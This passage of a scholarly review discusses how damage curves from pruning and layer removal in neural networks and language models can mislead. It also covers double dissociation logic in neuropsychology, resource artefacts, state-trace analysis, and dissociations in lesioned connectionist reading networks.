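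If a researcher smoothly turns a layer's output down from full strength to zero, every later computation in models like these changes continuously, so the logits can't jump. They can still fall very steeply, and a steep fall in the margin would be evidence about the mechanism that a steep fall in accuracy would not provide.

### Pruning as a phase transition

Pesce, He and Caldarelli describe the collapse of their small image classifiers as a phase transition, like the loss of magnetism when a magnet gets too hot. Pesce and colleagues fitted accuracy to the formula

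A ∝ (p − p_c)^μ

where p is the share of connections left, p_c is a critical share and μ is a constant. They fitted a formula of the same form to prediction entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its answers over the ten classes. For one of their four combinations of network and data set, the results fluctuated too much for a reliable fit.

They classify the transition as second-order. In physics, this means that a quantity reaches zero without a jump, and only its slope changes abruptly. So even by their own account, pruning doesn't make performance jump.

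Accuracy and prediction entropy depend only on which class gets the highest score. Pesce and colleagues also tracked the average uncertainty of individual predictions, which depends on all the class probabilities. This uncertainty was still below its maximum after accuracy and prediction entropy had levelled off at their lowest values, so they infer that some information about the image was still getting through. Accuracy and prediction entropy therefore made the collapse look more complete than it was.

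The horizontal axis also affects the shape. The pruning steps were equal in size, so the last 1% of connections takes up only 50 of the 5,000 steps, and a decline within that range looks like a cliff. On a logarithmic axis from 100% to 0.1% of connections, the range from 1% to 0.1% would fill a third of the plot's width.

The best evidence that something changed inside the networks is that their weights were rearranged most near the collapse, which no scoring rule could cause. But with so few connections left, the retraining after each removal probably changed the remaining weights a lot anyway. To identify a phase transition, physicists usually also check whether the change gets sharper as the system gets larger. A power law fitted at a single size is much weaker evidence, because many smooth curves look like power laws over a short range.

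Other recent studies disagree about how much the collapse depends on the pruning method. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) found a cliff in accuracy under different pruning schedules and in different kinds of network, and concluded that the cliff is not an artefact of any one strategy. It could still be an artefact of measuring accuracy, which all the comparisons did. The paper's stronger finding is that changes past the cliff were concentrated in a few layers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that methods which prune a language model in one go fail when around 70% of the weights are removed, whereas a method that prunes in stages keeps the model working at 90%, so at least the position of the cliff depends on the method.

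### Averages that hide jumps

Averaging has the opposite effect to a threshold. It can smooth the jumps out of learning curves, as it can with damage curves. The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that very different individual curves can have the same average. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, illustrate this with 50 simulated learners. Each learner guesses until it suddenly discovers a rule, then answers almost perfectly, but they discover it at different times. The average of all 50 rises gently over the whole experiment, although no individual learner improves gradually.

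An older remedy, which Smith and Ell credit to Hayes, is to align learners' results at the point where each learner reaches a set standard before averaging them. In two experiments where people learned to sort images by a rule, Smith and Ell found that accuracy jumped from about 55% to about 96% between one block of six trials and the next.

This method can exaggerate a jump. If the standard is 83% correct, the block just before the standard is met must be below 83% and those after it must be above, so some of the difference comes from luck. To measure how much, Smith and Ell simulated 676 combinations of true ability before and after the change, and concluded that almost all of the jump was real. Anyone who aligns damaged networks at the point where each one collapses needs to check for the same bias.

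Neuroscientists have encountered the problem in animal studies. The review *Slow or sudden* argues that group averages have hidden how quickly many animals go from novice to expert. The problem is still unresolved in research on memory for repeated lists. *Revisiting Hebb* notes that nearly every experiment shows gradual improvement in the group average, but that this does not guarantee gradual learning in any individual.

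Averaging can change the form of a learning curve even when every individual improves smoothly. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) reports that averages of exponential curves tend to follow a power law. If two learners start with the same number of errors, and one halves its errors every session while the other halves them every ten sessions, their average error falls by 28% in the first session but by only 7% in the eleventh, because by then the slow learner makes almost all the remaining errors. Someone who saw only the average might think that learning was approaching a plateau. Networks trained from different random seeds can also learn at different speeds.

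### The order of removal

The order of removal, which decided whether the scale-free network declined slowly or fell apart, matters even for an additive structure. Suppose one head supplies 40% of the signal, another supplies 20%, and eight more supply 5% each. This is the percentage of the signal left under three orders of removal:

| Heads removed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
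| Random order (average) | 90 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Largest first | 60 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Smallest first | 95 | 90 | 75 | 60 | 40 |

Only the random order gives the expected straight line. Removing the largest first gives an early drop, and removing the smallest first gives a gentle decline followed by a collapse.

A ranking made in advance can also go wrong when components interact. Suppose A and B are copies, either of which can supply 40% of the signal, while C and D supply 30% each. Removing A or B alone has no effect, so both rank as least important. A researcher who removes the two lowest-ranked components therefore removes both copies and is left with 60% of the signal. A greedy procedure measures every remaining component again after each removal. It would also start with A, but it would then find that removing B loses 40% of the signal. It would remove C instead, which leaves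 70%.

Gromov and colleagues found that the order in which they removed layers from Llama-2-70B had a large effect. When they chose the block to remove by similarity, accuracy held up until a large share of the layers was gone. When they removed the deepest layers first, always keeping the final layer, accuracy soon fell towards chance and the loss rose rapidly even with little pruning. After healing, the two orders gave almost the same curves. The shoulder in the unhealed model therefore depended on the order of removal as much as on the model.

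Shi and colleagues designed their greedy procedure to postpone collapse for as long as possible. At each step it removes the layer that changes the residual stream least. If accuracy drops too far, it starts again with a different set, so the points on the curve do not always represent increasing damage to the same network. When the number of layers removed from Llama3-8B rose from seven to eight, for example, the procedure restored layers 18, 19 and 20 and removed layers 25 to 28 instead.

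The choice of removal method affects scores even after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues removed 31% of the layers of Llama3-8B in four different ways, fine-tuned the resulting models, and found average scores ranging from 50% to 85%. With one method, the MMLU score rose from 31% to 60% as the share of layers removed increased from 12.5% to 31%. Removing more layers is unlikely to have added knowledge, so the fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the shape of that curve.

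### Checks on a curve

When accuracy drops suddenly, the most informative thing to plot beside it is the margin on each question. The threshold is enough to explain the drop if the margins decline steadily and cross zero at about the same level of damage, but not if they fall steeply together. The test also needs enough questions to register a low score. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends repeating the comparison with different prompts and subsets of the questions.

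A flat curve needs a second measure too. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed attention layers from language models and measured how much the models relied on the words that an explanation method had marked as important. For Llama-2 on a set of tweets, this reliance score fell from 0.072 to 0.017 with four layers removed, then rose to 0.110 with eight removed. Across the study, changes in reliance did not necessarily match the drops in accuracy, so a model whose accuracy stays the same may be reaching its answers differently.

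Researchers should also plot every run separately and remove components in several orders, including random ones. Random controls must match the real lesion in more than size. Pesce and colleagues shuffled the wiring of a pruned network while keeping the number of connections at each node. The shuffled network could still learn, though less well than the original model. A random network with the same total number of connections could not learn at all. If they had compared the pruned network only with this random one, the exact wiring would have seemed essential, when much of the benefit came from how many connections each node had.

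## Double dissociation and what it can show

A patient with brain damage, like each of Lashley's rats, supplies only one point on a damage curve, and neuropsychologists can't choose the size or location of the injury. But they can give the patient several tasks. A patient who does well on one task and badly on another shows a dissociation between the two. If a second patient shows the opposite pattern, the two patients together show a double dissociation, which many researchers have taken as the best available evidence that the tasks depend on separate parts.

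The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, partly in response to Lashley. Davies traces the argument in *Double Dissociation*. Teuber knew that damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If the same damage left touch unharmed, the temporal lobes might serve vision and not touch, but they might also serve both, with vision more fragile. Lashley had reported that any lesion of more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed rats' running of a complex maze, while lesions of up to 50% did not affect their running of a simpler one. This is also a dissociation, but it is weak evidence that rats have separate brain regions for hard and easy mazes.

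In 1988, the British neuropsychologist Tim Shallice made the same point about people. If a patient can read common words but not rare ones, the most likely explanation is that rare words are harder.

Teuber's remedy was to look for a second lesion, in a different place, that impaired touch and spared vision. If vision is simply more fragile, no lesion should do that. He called the combined pattern "what is needed for conclusive proof" of a specific function. Later researchers kept the name but dropped the requirement that the two lesions be in different places. They also used the pattern to infer separate components of the mind rather than separate places in the brain.

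### Two ways of failing to read

The best-known double dissociation concerns reading aloud. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives the scores of two patients with brain damage. KT correctly read all the regular words and pronounceable non-words, but only 47% of irregular words, which are not pronounced as their spelling suggests. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words.

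Difficulty alone does not explain this. If non-words were harder than irregular words, KT should have done worse on the non-words, and if irregular words were harder, WB should have lost the ability to read them first.

The usual explanation is the dual-route model. One route looks up the pronunciation of a whole word, and the other converts letters to sounds by rule. Either route gives the right pronunciation for "mint". Only the look-up route does for "pint", because the rules would make it rhyme with "mint", and only the rule route can pronounce "slint", because it isn't a word. According to this model, KT had damage to the look-up route and WB to the rule route. The two routes are redundant for regular words, so damage to just one should leave the reading of those words intact, as it did in KT.

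### The resource artefact

Shallice showed that two patients can have opposite dissociations even when only one part of the system is damaged. Suppose both tasks depend on a single resource, and an injury leaves a share r of it. Let performance on task 1 equal r, and performance on task 2 equal

r² / (r² + (1 − r)²)

Task 1 declines steadily with damage. Task 2 holds up better at first and then falls steeply through the middle of the range. Two patients with different amounts of damage would get these scores:

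| Patient | Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Patient A is better at task 2 and patient B is better at task 1, so their dissociations go in opposite directions. But A and B differ only in how much of one resource they have lost.

Comparing the two patients on each task reveals the artefact, because A does better than B on both. If both tasks depend on a single resource, and having more of it never makes performance worse, then the patient with more of it left will do at least as well as the other on every task, whatever the two curves look like. To rule out a single resource, a researcher needs to show that one patient does better on the first task and the other does better on the second, not just that each patient has a different best task.

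Comparing one patient's scores on two tasks is also risky because the result depends on how hard the researcher made the tests. If harder questions halved every score on task 2, A would get 0.42 and B would get 0.08. Both would then do better on task 1, and the double dissociation would disappear even though neither patient had changed. A would still score higher than B on both tasks.

Many researchers instead require each patient to score in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Davies points out that this is not enough. Suppose the normal range begins at 90%, and A scores 99% on task 1 and 89% on task 2, while B scores 70% and 91%. Each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other, but their scores on task 2 differ by only two points, which could easily be chance. If their true scores on task 2 are equal, a single resource is enough to explain the results, because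 B could have less of it and the loss might not affect task 2. The difference between the patients therefore has to be statistically reliable on each task.

### Patients whose scores cross

Some real cases pass this test. Bullinaria describes two patients, CAV and PW, who were tested on reading abstract words (such as "truth") and concrete words (such as "table"). CAV read more of the abstract words (55% to PW's 13%), and PW read more of the concrete words (67% to CAV's 36%). If one resource served both kinds of word, and the two patients had been alike before their injuries, the patient with more of it left should have done at least as well as the other on both.

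KT and WB almost certainly pass too, although WB's 90% covers regular as well as irregular words. KT was far better at reading non-words. If at least a fifth of the words in WB's test were irregular, WB read at least half of those correctly, even if every error was on an irregular word. KT read 47%.

The condition that the patients were alike before injury matters because, without it, damage to a single resource can produce both patients' scores. Suppose that a person's score is the share of the resource left multiplied by how strongly the person had learned that kind of word, with a ceiling of 100%. Let CAV and PW each have a tenth of the resource left. Strengths of 5.5 for abstract words and 3.6 for concrete words give CAV's scores exactly, and strengths of 1.3 for abstract words and 6.7 for concrete words give PW's. Before the injuries, with the whole resource intact, all four products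 would have been above the ceiling, so both people would have read every word and no ordinary reading test would have revealed the difference between them.

So a single damaged resource can produce crossing scores if people differ enough beforehand. PW and CAV would have had to differ a lot, since the ratio of abstract to concrete strength is about eight times higher for CAV than for PW. Neuropsychologists usually assume that all healthy people share the same mental components, though Davies notes that this assumption allows each component to work better in some people than in others. Different researchers also published the two cases, PW's in 1977 and CAV's in 1981, and the comparison is less secure if their word lists differed in difficulty.

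### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and proposed a stricter pattern, reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define it using two pairs of conditions. In one pair, performance on both tasks is higher in the same condition. In the other pair, performance is higher in one condition for task 1 and in the other condition for task 2. The pairs may share a condition, so three conditions, or three patients, are enough.

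The extra comparison guards against a process that helps one task and hurts the other. Suppose people see a list of words and then take a memory test in which they have to accept the old words and reject new ones. Person P accepts 90% of the old words and rejects 50% of the new ones, while Q accepts 60% and rejects 85%. Their scores cross, but a single variable could explain this, since P may just be readier than Q to say "old". A third person, R, accepts 95% and rejects 90%. Readiness to say "old" can't explain why R beats P on both scores, because it would have raised one and lowered the other.

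The usual assumption about brain damage is that more of a process can only improve performance or leave it unchanged. Under that assumption, one crossing is enough to rule out a single-process explanation, as Kadlec and van Rooij also point out. This is why CAV and PW count as evidence even though together they provide only two data points.

All these comparisons depend only on which of two scores on the same task is higher, so the changes of scale that worried Loftus don't affect them. Those changes can reverse the claim that A is better at task 2 than at task 1, because it compares scores on different tasks.

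State-trace analysis turns the same idea into a graph. The mathematical psychologist Donald Bamber introduced it in 1979, and Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014) explain its logic in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*. Each patient or condition is a point, with its score on task 1 on the horizontal axis and its score on task 2 on the vertical. If both scores depend on a single hidden variable and rise with it, all the points must lie on one rising curve. Stretching either axis changes the curve's shape but can't make it fall. The points in the resource artefact, (0.30, 0.16), (0.50, 0.50) and (0.70, 0.84), do lie on a rising curve. The line from PW to CAV slopes downwards, so no rising curve can pass through both points.

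A good deal of published evidence fails this standard. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) reanalysed experiments from 9 papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning that other researchers had cited as support for two distinct mental processes or systems. In one experiment, people judged whether arguments were logically valid, sometimes under time pressure. The arguments were valid or invalid and had believable or unbelievable conclusions, which made four kinds. Under pressure, people's judgements depended less on validity and more on whether the conclusion was believable, which the original researchers took as evidence of a fast intuitive process alongside a slow deliberate one. But when Stephens and colleagues plotted the acceptance rates with pressure against those without it, the four points fell very close to a rising curve, so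 a single sense of how strong an argument is could have produced all of them. Much of the evidence on reasoning and most of the evidence on category learning failed in the same way.

Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, objected to that last conclusion. They proved that a set of results fits a single rising curve if and only if no two conditions cross. Almost all the category-learning studies had predicted only single dissociations, in which a change harms one task more than another, and these are compatible with a rising curve. The plots therefore could not show that the dissociations were absent. The objection is correct, and the dissociations are still in the data, but one variable can still account for them. This was Teuber's reason for distrusting single dissociations.

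### Variables and parts

Even points that clearly leave the curve show only that more than one variable changed, not that the variables belong to different parts. Ashby and Bamber illustrate this with a ball fired from a cannon. The speed and angle at which the ball leaves the barrel determine its flight, so a state-trace plot of its height, range and time in the air would be two-dimensional. One observer might see a single process, Newton's laws. Another might count two, the charge of powder that sets the speed and the elevation of the barrel that sets the direction. A third might also count two, but mean horizontal motion and vertical motion. All three views are reasonable and consistent with the plot.

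Dunn and colleagues had already conceded that the method cannot distinguish two parameters of one system from parameters of two systems. They also describe the opposite error, which is to infer a single variable from points on a single curve when several variables always moved together. If two parts of the brain lie side by side and every stroke in a sample damages both equally, the patients' scores will lie on a rising curve, and the plot will not show that there are two parts.

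Dunn and Kirsner had claimed that a reversed association requires processes that vary independently, but Kadlec and van Rooij found that it can also occur when one process gets stronger as the other gets weaker. In a slightly simplified version of their counter-example, performance on task 2 depends only on process p, and performance on task 1 is the sum of p and a second process equal to −p². As damage lowers p from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, performance on task 2 falls steadily, while performance on task 1 rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and then returns to 0.16. The tasks move in opposite directions after the first reduction and fall together after the second, which is a reversed association produced by changes in p alone. Self-repair in a transformer has the same form, because later heads do more when earlier ones do less. A researcher who turned one head down in steps could in principle see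 a reversed association between two tasks without intervening on a second head.

### In series or in parallel

Two separable parts can be arranged in series or in parallel, and a double dissociation may look the same either way. Suppose that both tasks need stage A and then stage B. Task 1 makes A do two operations and B one, and task 2 makes A do one and B two. If each operation in A succeeds with probability a, each in B succeeds with probability b, and the operations are independent, the scores are a²b and ab². Now take one patient in whom an injury has cut a to 0.5, and another in whom it has cut b to 0.5:

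| Patient | a | b | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to stage A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Damage to stage B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A different patient does better on each task, even though destroying either stage would abolish performance on both tasks. Two separate modules in parallel, one for each task, would give the same four scores if the first patient's injury left the modules working at 0.25 and 0.50 and the second patient's left them at 0.50 and 0.25.

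Bullinaria notes that researchers have explained the data from KT and WB with both parallel and serial models. The dual-route model has two parallel routes. A rival proposal attributes problems like WB's to damage at a later stage, which represents speech sounds and is needed for all reading aloud. On this account, real words survive the damage because their sound patterns are more stable than those of non-words. This probably doesn't explain every case, since Davies reports that some patients who struggle with non-words have no general trouble with speech sounds. But it is a serial explanation of a pattern that many people took to be a signature of parallel routes.

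Dissociations can still refute a chain that rules them out, as two early cases in the field show. In the 1960s, the dominant theory of memory held that information reaches long-term memory only by passing through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this theory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory, as if the chain had broken after its first link. A patient called KF did not fit the theory, because KF could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first told her colleague Shallice about the case, he replied that it was theoretically impossible.

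KF learned pairs of words but could not hold on to two digits. A defender of the chain could offer a resource explanation, that learning needs very little short-term memory and KF had just enough left, but this is hard to reconcile with a deficit that severe. Researchers moved instead towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

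The second case, GR, concerned reading for meaning. According to theories of the time, a reader had to turn print into sound before understanding it. GR read "guilty" aloud as "hangman" and "daughter" as "sister". GR had evidently understood some of the meaning of "guilty", even though "hangman" shares no sounds with it.

KF and HM together form a double dissociation, but HM's case was consistent with the chain. KF's case alone contradicted it, because it was a single dissociation in the direction that the chain ruled out. The result excluded one particular order of stages, but memory could still depend on a different series of stages.

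### Chance and the choice of patients

Even when scores on two tasks are correlated across patients, it is common for one patient to do better than another on the first task and worse on the second. Roelofs (2024), in *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150*, reanalysed data from 30 stroke patients with damage to the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links language areas at the side and front of the brain. The patients' scores for naming pictures and repeating words correlated at 0.73, so a patient who was bad at one was usually bad at the other. But patient 1 named 95% of the pictures and repeated 60% of the words, while patient 5 named 28% and repeated 100%.

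Thirty patients make 435 pairs. If scores on both tasks follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.73, about 24% of pairs, or roughly a hundred, will cross, meaning that each patient scores higher than the other on one task. Some of those crossings will be large, and a researcher who searches all the pairs can pick out the largest. There is similar selection in the literature. Bullinaria observes that the best-known patients are naturally those with the clearest dissociations, because they constrain theories most. If each pair had a 1% chance of showing a convincing double dissociation by luck alone, we would expect about four in a sample of this size.

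Luck affects scores more on a short test. Someone who would get 80% of words right in the long run has a 12% chance of scoring 60% or less on a test of ten words, and an 11% chance of scoring 100%. With a hundred words, both results are very unlikely. The gap between patients 1 and 5 in repetition could be luck if the test was very short. The gap in naming, 95% against 28%, is much too wide to be luck.

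To check that a gap was not due to chance, neuropsychologists can test the selected patients again with new items. A chance gap is unlikely to recur, so one that survives is probably a real difference between the patients. Averaging over many patients would also reduce the noise, but two patients with the same diagnosis may have damage to different components, and their average would then describe neither. Neuropsychologists therefore need single cases and have to retest them.

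If the difference between patients 1 and 5 is real, Roelofs explains it by two neighbouring tracts inside the bundle, one for naming and one for repetition. Because the tracts run close together, a stroke usually damages both, which accounts for the correlation, but sometimes it damages one more than the other. Association is therefore weak evidence of a shared part. In a computer model with two tracts, putting all of patient 1's damage in the repetition tract gave 57% for repetition and 100% for naming. Putting all of patient 5's damage in the naming tract gave 34% for naming and 100% for repetition. These figures are close to the patients' real scores, but the original study had not measured the two tracts separately, so the damage in the simulation was placed to fit the theory.

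Patient 1 might instead have had trouble hearing the words, and patient 5 trouble seeing the pictures. Roelofs replies that this would not explain why patient 1 named pictures so well with 31% of the bundle damaged, or why patient 5 repeated words perfectly with 55% damaged. This reply works only if a single shared tract has no spare capacity. If it has some, performance could still be on the flat early part of the damage curve at those levels, and the hearing and sight problems could explain patient 1's poor repetition and patient 5's poor naming.

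### How separate the parts have to be

Hearing and sight are separable, but rediscovering that would reveal little about language. Chater generalizes this objection in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*. Two tasks could share almost all their machinery, with only one tiny component specific to each, and damage to either of those components would still produce an extreme dissociation. For example, one person may be allergic to prawns but able to eat peanuts, while another is allergic to peanuts but able to eat prawns. It would be wrong to infer from this that people have separate digestive systems for the two foods.

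The special components don't each have to belong to only one task. Throwing the javelin and putting the shot both use the whole hand, but they press on different patches of skin, so a blister can spoil one without affecting the other. Backup strategies can also produce a double dissociation. Picking fruit and writing on a blackboard both normally use the legs and the right hand. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write legibly, while a person with injured legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit.

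Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, had reached a similar conclusion by systematically damaging a simple electrical system. They argued that even when a system is made of modules, double dissociations will typically fail to reveal what the modules are. Shallice himself gave a case with no modules. If one patient is blind at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and another at 15 degrees, they form a perfect double dissociation, but the cells that handle the two positions belong to one continuous map.

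But in each of these examples, the two injuries are in different places. The blisters are on different patches of skin, and one injury is to the legs while the other is to the right hand. You could correctly infer from the crossing scores that at least two things can go wrong independently, but not that each task has its own system. So Chater's cases don't refute the argument against a single resource, though they undermine the much stronger conclusion that people often drew from it. Simulations of damaged networks by Plaut and by Bullinaria and Chater led to a similar dispute about what to call a module.

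Davies replies that the ambitious conclusion was never supposed to follow by logic, since no evidence in science entails the theory that explains it. A double dissociation supports separate modules when they are the best explanation of it, and other evidence can make a different explanation better. On this view, other possible explanations are no more damaging to neuropsychology than to any other field. Still, Shallice had complained in 1988 that his colleagues were treating explanations based on separate modules as "almost having the force of a logical inference", which suggests that they needed the warning that the conclusion doesn't follow by logic.

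Chater's view is closer to this than the title of his paper might suggest. He accepts that data from patients can constrain theories, and that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. His example is WB's dissociation between real words and non-words. But he rejects double dissociation as a general principle that applies regardless of the case.

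How strong the evidence from a double dissociation is therefore depends on what the rival theories allow. KF's pattern had a probability close to zero under the memory chain, so one patient shifted the odds a long way. Crossing scores like those of CAV and PW are nearly as improbable under a single resource. They are much less useful for distinguishing two parallel routes from two stages in series, or from two regions of one continuous system, because all of these can produce them.

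Knowing where the damage is can help separate those explanations. Teuber's original definition required two different lesion sites, and Davies argues that evidence about location can make a double dissociation more useful for choosing between theories, even theories that are only about the mind. For example, if scans showed that patient 1's damage lay mostly in the repetition tract and patient 5's mostly in the naming tract, that would support the two-tract theory. If the two tracts were equally damaged in both patients, hearing and sight would be the better guess.

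## Dissociations in damaged artificial networks

Neuropsychologists have to infer from test scores how a patient's brain is organized, but researchers who build an artificial network know how its parts connect. They can therefore damage a network that has no separate part for either of two tasks and see whether a double dissociation still appears. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, reported one in a reading network with no separable components, but Bullinaria and Chater (1995) concluded that such networks show only single dissociations once they are large enough.

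### A reading network with two pathways

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, built the network to imitate a disorder in which people misread words as others with a related meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". It learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. The words formed 20 pairs, each made up of a concrete word and an abstract word that differed by one letter, such as "rope" and "role".

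The spelling of a word entered the network at 32 units. In the direct pathway, these fed 10 intermediate units, which fed 98 semantic units, each representing a feature of meaning such as "has legs" or "relates to money". Another 10 units, called clean-up units, took input from the semantic units and sent output back to them. Over several cycles, this loop pulled a roughly correct set of features towards the exact meaning of a known word. A second network of similar design then turned the meaning into sounds.

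Plaut and Shallice removed a random share of the connections at one site, tested all 40 words, and repeated this 50 times for each site and level of damage. These are the average percentages of words the network got right:

| Damage | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections from spelling to intermediate units | 53 | 25 |
| 40% of connections from semantic to clean-up units | 57 | 62 |
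| 70% of connections from semantic to clean-up units | 28 | 43 |

In the first and last rows, the network with damage to the direct pathway did better on concrete words, and the one with heavy damage to the clean-up loop did better on abstract words, much like the patients PW and CAV. Damage to a single resource can't explain this crossover.

Both pathways processed both kinds of word. The difference arose because Plaut and Shallice, following earlier theories, gave concrete words richer meanings, with an average of 18.2 features against 4.7 for abstract words. The extra features made the clean-up loop more effective for concrete words, so it could often correct errors on them after damage to the direct pathway. Abstract words relied less on the loop and more on the direct pathway, so the network could still read many of them when the loop was badly damaged.

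The states of the clean-up units in the intact network support this explanation. For concrete words, most of the units were close to fully on or fully off, but for abstract words they tended to stay near the halfway point, where they contributed little. Plaut and Shallice also predicted that, before clean-up, the network would organize abstract words by meaning better than concrete ones, since abstract words relied more on the direct pathway, but they found the reverse.

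The dissociation also depended on the amount of damage. The two kinds of word differed by no more than five points when up to 40% of the connections from semantic to clean-up units were removed, and the gap reached 13 points only when half were removed. An experimenter who tried only light damage would have found a single dissociation, at the other site.

### Large networks and small ones

Bullinaria and Chater studied a simpler design, in which input units feed one layer of hidden units and these feed the output units. Bullinaria explains their conclusion using a network with 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units. It learned regular items, which follow a shared rule, and irregular items, which don't. In reading aloud, for example, the weight changes from training on "dint" also help with "tint", while those from training on "pint" make performance on "tint" slightly worse. Regular items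 reinforce one another, so the network learns them sooner and more thoroughly.

Each output unit multiplies the activity of every hidden unit by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. If the right answer is 1, a common standard counts any output above 0.9 as correct, which requires a total above about 2.2. Suppose training has brought the total to 10 for a regular item and 4 for an irregular one. In a large network, randomly removing half the connections roughly halves both totals, to 5 and 2, so only the irregular item fails. The irregular item fails once about 45% of the connections are gone, and the regular item fails at about 78%.

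One number, the share of connections left, describes the state of a network under this kind of damage. That share acts as a single resource, so one damaged copy of the network can't score higher than another on regular items and lower on irregular ones. Removing hidden units, shrinking all the weights and adding random noise to the weights also harmed performance on irregular items more than on regular ones.

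The argument fails if individual connections matter too much. Bullinaria measures this with a contribution ratio, which is the input from one connection divided by the total input to the output unit:

C = c / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Suppose three connections contribute 12, −8 and 1, for a total of 5. The first connection's ratio to the total is 2.4, and removing it leaves −7, which changes the output from a confident 1 to a confident 0. If a hundred connections contribute 0.05 each, the total is still 5, but each ratio is 0.01 and removing one connection leaves 4.95. Only removing dozens brings the total below 2.2. This tolerance of damage is called graceful degradation. The network here has the same additive structure as in earlier sections, with a threshold applied to the sum.

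Bullinaria trained networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the same items and compared 10,000 ratios of single contributions to the total from each. With 30 units, many single contributions were larger than the total, so removing one could change the output drastically. Very few were that large with 100 units. In small networks, these changes can produce dissociations in either direction because each hidden unit acts as its own module. Bullinaria and Chater found that the apparent double dissociations became single ones as they enlarged the networks. Avoiding the problem can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

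In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained 20 networks, each with 16 hidden units, on a task devised by Bullinaria and Chater. The network must copy eight bits but flip the last three if the first four are all the same. They then ablated one hidden unit at a time. In an average network, about five of the 16 ablations harmed the items with flipped bits more than the plain copies, and about four harmed the plain copies more. In one network that they examined closely, the three units whose loss most harmed the flipped items were the three that had learned to detect those items.

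The errors caused by ablating a unit may not reveal everything the unit does. In a network trained on logic problems, ablating one unit caused errors only on "if … then" problems, although the unit also responded to "not both … and" problems. Other units could evidently solve those problems without it.

Size could also explain a second finding about Plaut's network. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, point out that random damage to either of its pathways sometimes produced the opposite of the usual deficit. Two networks could therefore form a double dissociation after equal damage to the same pathway. Malharin and Magnuson found the same in a simpler network that mapped the sounds of 60 concrete and 20 abstract words directly to meanings. They trained it ten times, made ten copies of each version, and randomly removed between 10%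 and 80% of the connections from sound to meaning. Double dissociations appeared at every level of damage.

Chance alone would produce some of these. If every word had a 50% chance of surviving, regardless of type, two or three of the hundred copies would do more than 25 points better on concrete words, and another two or three would do that much better on abstract words. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* likewise attributes apparent double dissociations in another single-route network to the two tails of a bell curve. The remedy for patients was to retest the selected ones, but that wouldn't help here because a damaged network gives the same answers every time. The gap would recur even though it came from the luck of which connections were removed. The experimenter has to look at the whole distribution of lesions.

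The difference between Plaut's two sites appears in averages over 50 lesions, so chance does not explain it. Plaut and Shallice also got similar results from a second network with a different input architecture. In the simpler network, damage to the connections among the semantic units also produced only deficits for concrete words, as heavy damage to the clean-up loop had on average.

### Frequent verbs and regular verbs

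Results from another network seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater more directly. In 1993, Virginia Marchman trained a network with 45 input units, 45 hidden units and 60 output units to produce the past tense of English verbs. Damage impaired its performance most on regular verbs and left irregular verbs relatively unharmed.

Bullinaria traces this to how often the network saw each verb, although Marchman had described it as an effect of regularity. Marchman had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones, because irregular verbs are more common in English. Frequency has the same effect as regularity, since every extra presentation pushes the total further past the threshold. When Bullinaria presented some irregular items 20 times as often as some regular ones, the network learned the frequent irregular items first and lost them later.

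Bullinaria then varied the frequency ratio over five orders of magnitude and found that choosing the right ratio could produce any desired dissociation. The architecture stayed the same throughout, with 100 hidden units and no part reserved for either kind of item. The direction of a single dissociation can therefore depend entirely on the training data, so Marchman's result does not show that regular verbs have their own, more fragile mechanism.

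At a ratio of about 30, the two effects nearly balanced. Light damage harmed regular items more and heavy damage harmed irregular items more, which is a resource artefact. Removing hidden units and removing connections also shifted the balance at different rates. Bullinaria obtained a double dissociation with crossing scores in a fully distributed network by comparing a copy that had lost hidden units with one that had lost connections.

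Bullinaria accepts that this is an exception to the earlier conclusion. It requires two balanced factors and two kinds of damage, but irregularity and frequency may sometimes balance in real vocabularies. They go together because irregular words tend to become regular or drop out of a language unless people use them often. Retraining can also reverse the dissociation in a single damaged network, because relearning favours whatever the network learns fastest.

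### The word "module"

The two sides agree about most of what the networks did. Bullinaria accepts Plaut's double dissociation and says they disagree only about whether to call the two damaged sites modules. Researchers define the term very differently. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defines a module as innate, hard-wired and closed off from information elsewhere in the mind, while the psychologist Max Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests that researchers avoid the word.

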